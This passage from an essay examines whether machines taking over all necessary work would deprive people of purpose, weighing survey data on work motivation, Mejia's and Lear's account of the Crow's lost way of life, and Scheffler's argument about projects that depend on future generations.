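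Loved ones also come first in Opinium's *UK Life Purpose Report 2026* (2026), based on a survey of 2,000 British adults. Among people who believed in a life purpose, 67% named loved ones as a source of it and 36% named hobbies. Only 32% of all respondents said they knew what their purpose was, and 11% said they knew it and were living it fully. The claim that everyone will lose their purpose assumes that everyone has one, and many people don't seem sure that they do, though some of them may have a purpose without thinking of it in those terms.

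These surveys are evidence against the idea that purpose requires a job. They are less useful for testing whether purpose requires being needed. A father who answers "my children" may be thinking of how much he loves them or how much they depend on him, and he has probably never had to separate the two.

Susskind notes that ancient Thebes barred people from office unless they had kept out of trade for ten years, and that Aristotle thought a citizen should not live as an artisan. Such men plainly did not get their purpose from a job. But their cities needed them as soldiers and magistrates, so their example shows only that people can do without employment, not that they can do without being needed.

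Harari's better example is the many ultra-Orthodox Jewish men in Israel who study scripture all their lives and never take a job. He reports that they are more satisfied with life than any other group in the country. Their wives' wages and state subsidies support them, and the economy would manage without their studies. However, they believe God commands them to study, and their neighbours honour them for it, so their contentment is little comfort to an atheist whose neighbours don't care how she spends her days.

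The painter Maslova-Levin described something closer to that on her blog in 2016. She didn't have to earn a living, and she wrote that having nothing that required her to work often felt as if she herself were "not needed". She divided her days between painting and a rather desperate search for some way to contribute. So the second step seems true of her and false of a man who is happy alone with his Schubert. Anyone who claims that either of them is mistaken about their own purpose would need a strong argument.

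*What Do You Mean, "What Does It All Mean?"* (Speed, Coleman and Langston, 2018) examined how Americans responded to the statement that life is meaningful only if you provide the meaning yourself. Atheists and people without a religion were more likely to agree than religious people were, but no more likely to think that life served no purpose. This suggests that people can believe in self-made meaning without despairing. They could still lose that meaning to machines, since a surgeon, for example, may find hers in operating on people.

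### Who is most exposed?

Jacobs sorted workers by what they valued most about their jobs. Across the four countries, 33% were "intrinsically" motivated, meaning they most valued a sense of purpose, learning new skills or contributing to society. Another 26% cared most about pay and benefits, 23% about the company of others and 17% about status. In the United States, pay came first with 38%, and 34% were intrinsically motivated.

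Professionals were only slightly more likely than craft workers to value work for its own sake (38% compared with 33%), and the proportion was almost the same at low, middle and high incomes. The warehouse worker disliked picking orders, but we can't assume that everyone in the same building did.

We can use these figures for a rough estimate of how many Americans have most to lose. In November, 59.3% of the adult population had a job, according to Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026), which reproduces the official statistics. If 33.5% of them are intrinsically motivated, then

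0.593 × 0.335 ≈ 0.20,

or about one adult in five. This may be slightly too high, because Jacobs left out workers who rated every aspect of work equally or thought none of them important. If none of those people are intrinsically motivated, the proportion across the four countries falls to 29% of workers, and the estimate to about 17% of adults.

The estimate treats all of these jobs as equally at risk, although a language model threatens a copywriter far more than a plumber. It also counts people who mainly enjoy learning, which they can do without being needed. But it leaves out students preparing for careers they may never have, and everyone whose purpose depends on unpaid work, such as caring for a disabled brother. It also leaves out workers who value their colleagues most, though they may find those friendships hard to replace. Jacobs's categories record only which aspect of work a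 person ranks highest, so someone who puts pay first may still find the job deeply meaningful.

People exposed to this loss could also still recover from it. In Jacobs's survey, 75% of workers said they would give up their job for a guaranteed income equal to their salary. Even among the intrinsically motivated, only 23% refused every offer up to 120% of their salary, compared with 14% of those who worked mainly for pay. The offers were hypothetical, so refusing meant giving up no real money. But if most people thought that leaving their job would destroy their purpose, we would expect many more to have refused.

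### What would they do instead?

Accepting the money doesn't mean wanting to be idle. Jacobs asked people what they would do if they lost their job and received a basic income. Among those who worked mainly for pay, 79% chose some form of leisure, such as rest, hobbies or travel. Among the intrinsically motivated, 57% said they would volunteer or care for someone. Among those who cared most about status, 55% said they would look for paid work or start a business.

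These are good plans for a person who loses a job while other people still need help. They are much less reliable in the world that the first step describes, where machines would do the volunteers' work too. The people who most value contributing would therefore have the most trouble finding a substitute, because they would look for another way to contribute, while those who want to rest or travel have less to fear.

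Ramamurti reports in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* that Americans prefer a jobs guarantee to a basic income as a response to job loss, because they value work. But once machines could do the guaranteed jobs better, Cordasco and Véliz's objection to protected jobs would also apply to a jobs guarantee.

### Predictions about other people

Many Americans expect AI to damage people's sense of purpose. In *Human Purpose in Peril* (2026), a survey by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, 64% of adults chose the statement that AI will undermine our sense of purpose and meaning "by replacing human beings in most tasks". The other 36% chose the alternative, that AI will help us find greater purpose "by freeing human beings from most routine tasks".

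One statement describes a world where AI does most tasks and the other a world where it does most routine tasks, so a person could consistently believe both. They might think that losing routine tasks would be liberating but losing most tasks would be dreadful. People who are unsure also have to choose between the statements. When the Imagining the Digital Future Center asked how confident people were that others would keep their motivation and purpose, 46% were not confident, 15% were, and 39% gave neither answer.

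More importantly, the 64% were making a forecast about people in general, not reporting that their own lives had lost meaning or even predicting that they would. Jacobs found that British and American workers expected AI to be worse for society than for themselves, although Danish and Indian workers expected the reverse. A woman may know that her own life revolves around her garden and her grandchildren, yet think of the public as workers who would be lost without their jobs. If everyone reasoned this way, they could all predict a crisis of purpose that never happened.

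The forecast could still be right. People have seen what happened to towns that lost their factories, and they may judge their neighbours more accurately than themselves. But the survey measures what Americans fear, and it is weak evidence that the fear will come true.

### When a culture loses its aim

These surveys all ask individuals about their own values or expectations. The philosopher Santiago Mejia thinks they miss the most serious danger, that a whole culture could lose the aim it is organised around.

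Mejia argues that paid work has that role in modern Western societies. Children go to school to prepare for it, adults do it, and old people retire from it. It separates weekends from weekdays, and it gives people an idea of an admirable person as hard-working, reliable and good at something useful. Even people without jobs live by it to some extent. A mother at home, for example, may be raising her son to have a career. Many jobs fall short of this ideal, but the people who hold them often share it and hope for a better job. Mejia mentions parenting as another such aim.

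Mejia uses the philosopher Jonathan Lear's account of the Crow to show what losing such an aim would be like. The Crow, a Native American people, hunted buffalo and fought neighbouring tribes. Not everyone hunted or fought, but the whole community lived by the same ideals. Girls as well as boys took their names from a famous warrior's deeds, and women won honour through their husbands' bravery. In the late nineteenth century the Crow moved to a reservation. Hunters had killed almost all the buffalo, and the US government forbade war between tribes.

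A young Crow man could still be brave, but he could no longer be brave in battle, which was what the Crow had meant by an excellent life. Their chief Plenty Coups said that after the buffalo went away "nothing happened". Pretty Shield, a medicine woman, said she was trying to live a life she did not understand. Mejia calls this a crisis of intelligibility. The Crow had fewer ways to succeed, and they had also lost the ideas they used to understand what success was.

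If Mejia is right, people who never loved their jobs could also suffer when work disappears. A teacher might no longer know what she is preparing her pupils for. A warehouse worker might not miss picking orders but still not know what to tell a teenage son about growing up.

Mejia argues that even if automation left some jobs, the ideal could not sustain a society that wants everyone to be able to flourish, because it would be open only to a few. This is a good argument, and the remaining jobs might even make things worse by reminding everyone else of what they lack.

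The comparison with the Crow is weaker as a prediction. They lost their freedom, most of their land and their main source of food under pressure from a foreign government. Any of these losses could make people feel that nothing worth telling had happened since. A society made rich by machines would lose its aim under far better conditions, and nobody has observed a society lose its aim without those other losses. Work also has rivals as a source of purpose that buffalo hunting may not have had. Many people in Western countries already measure a good life partly by their families, faith or friendships, so they would not have to invent a new ideal from nothing.

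Mejia's argument is about the transition to a world without work, and Mejia doesn't say whether such a world would be bad in the long run. Mejia recommends slowing the transition and teaching more history, philosophy and literature, so that people can see how differently other societies have lived. Such teaching might help a culture find a new aim, though it seems a slow way to help a 50-year-old accountant who has lost their work to machines.

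### Projects that depend on the future

Samuel Scheffler gives another reason to think that people's purposes depend on more than their own attitudes. In *Death and the Afterlife* (2013), he asks us to imagine living a normal lifespan while knowing that an asteroid will destroy the earth thirty days after we die. He also considers a scenario from P.D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, in which people can no longer have children but nobody dies early.

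Scheffler thinks many of our projects would then come to seem pointless. It is hard to see why anyone would start a long search for a cure for cancer. Less obviously, people might lose interest in writing novels or studying history, even though they could still enjoy the results themselves. He concludes that what we value depends to a surprising extent on people not yet born whom we will never meet. In one respect it depends on them more than on our own survival, because knowing that we will all die doesn't stop us from working.

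Machines that did all the necessary work could affect some projects in a similar way to the end of human births. A cancer researcher in the childless world has no future patients. If machines did her work, there would still be plenty of future patients, but they would get their cure without her.

Other projects would fare much better. Suppose a man teaches his granddaughter the songs his own grandmother sang. The songs will die with her if she belongs to the last generation, but if machines merely do all the work, she can teach them to her own grandchildren, who may have more time to learn them. Scheffler's argument therefore supports the universal claim only for projects that aim to supply something future people would otherwise lack. It gives reason for hope about projects of handing something on, as long as somebody wants to receive it.

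Frankfurt replied to Scheffler in the same book that many of the things we care about for their own sake would still matter without future generations. A person with a toothache, for example, would still have good reason to want a dentist. If these things would matter even when humanity is about to end, they should matter at least as much when it has a long and comfortable future.

### Is a shared loss easier to bear?

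Scheffler's childless world also suggests that a loss is not always easier to bear when everyone shares it. Everyone there is in the same position and nobody has reason to feel ashamed, but this does little to restore the point of cancer research.

Sharing the loss helps with the part of it that comes from comparison. A man at home on a Tuesday morning would no longer have to explain himself, and his friends would be free to go fishing with him. People could also work together to change customs that none of them could change alone. For example, a town full of retired engineers might come to admire people who restore old clocks.

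The rest of the loss would probably be heavier. When a shipyard closes, a welder can look for work in a city where builders still need welders, or train as a nurse, because the loss is local. If machines took over everything, he would have no such alternatives. His friends could sympathise, but they couldn't give him anything useful to do, because they would be looking for it themselves. They could still want to see him, and that might be enough for some people.

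Whether it helps that other people have lost their work too depends on what a person has lost. Someone who mainly felt like a failure beside their working neighbours would be better off if the neighbours also stopped working. The mathematician would gain much less, because theorems are no easier to discover when every other mathematician has stopped discovering them too. Understanding the model's proof could even be less enjoyable if few colleagues cared to discuss it.

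### Would it last beyond one generation?

People can only lose a purpose they have had or expected to have. A child born after machines had taken over all the necessary work would never plan to be a doctor, and so would never have to give up that plan. Lederman likewise expects that the children of today's professionals will know how to live without work.

Jacobs's survey provides modest support for this. Among workers aged 18 to 29, the intrinsically motivated asked for hardly more money to leave their jobs than those who worked mainly for pay. The gap was widest among workers aged 55 and over: 20% of the intrinsically motivated refused every offer, compared with 12% of those who worked mainly for pay. Jacobs suggests that older people may have had longer to grow attached to their work. If so, people who never start a career will not form that attachment. But older workers may also have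 better jobs or have grown up with different ideas about work, and a survey taken at one time can't separate these explanations.

The history of the Crow is more hopeful than Plenty Coups's best-known remark suggests. He lived for decades on the reservation, where he farmed, urged young people to get an education and travelled to Washington to defend his people's land. Lear thinks Plenty Coups found a new way to be courageous after the old one became impossible. But his people badly needed someone to do these things, so he was replacing one way of being needed with another, which might not be possible in a world of perfect machines.

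How the next generation fares also depends on whether being needed is good in itself or only something people today have learned to want. If it is only a learned want, the problem could disappear as later generations stop learning it. But if being needed is good in itself, people could go without it and never know what they were missing, like a boy who has grown up without friends and thinks he prefers his own company. They would not feel that they had lost a purpose, so they would not report the loss in a survey.

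The change is also unlikely to fall neatly between two generations. If machines take over different kinds of work at different times, several generations may each prepare for careers that disappear. A student now training to be a radiologist has already absorbed the old ideal of a useful career, and may have only a few years to live by it.
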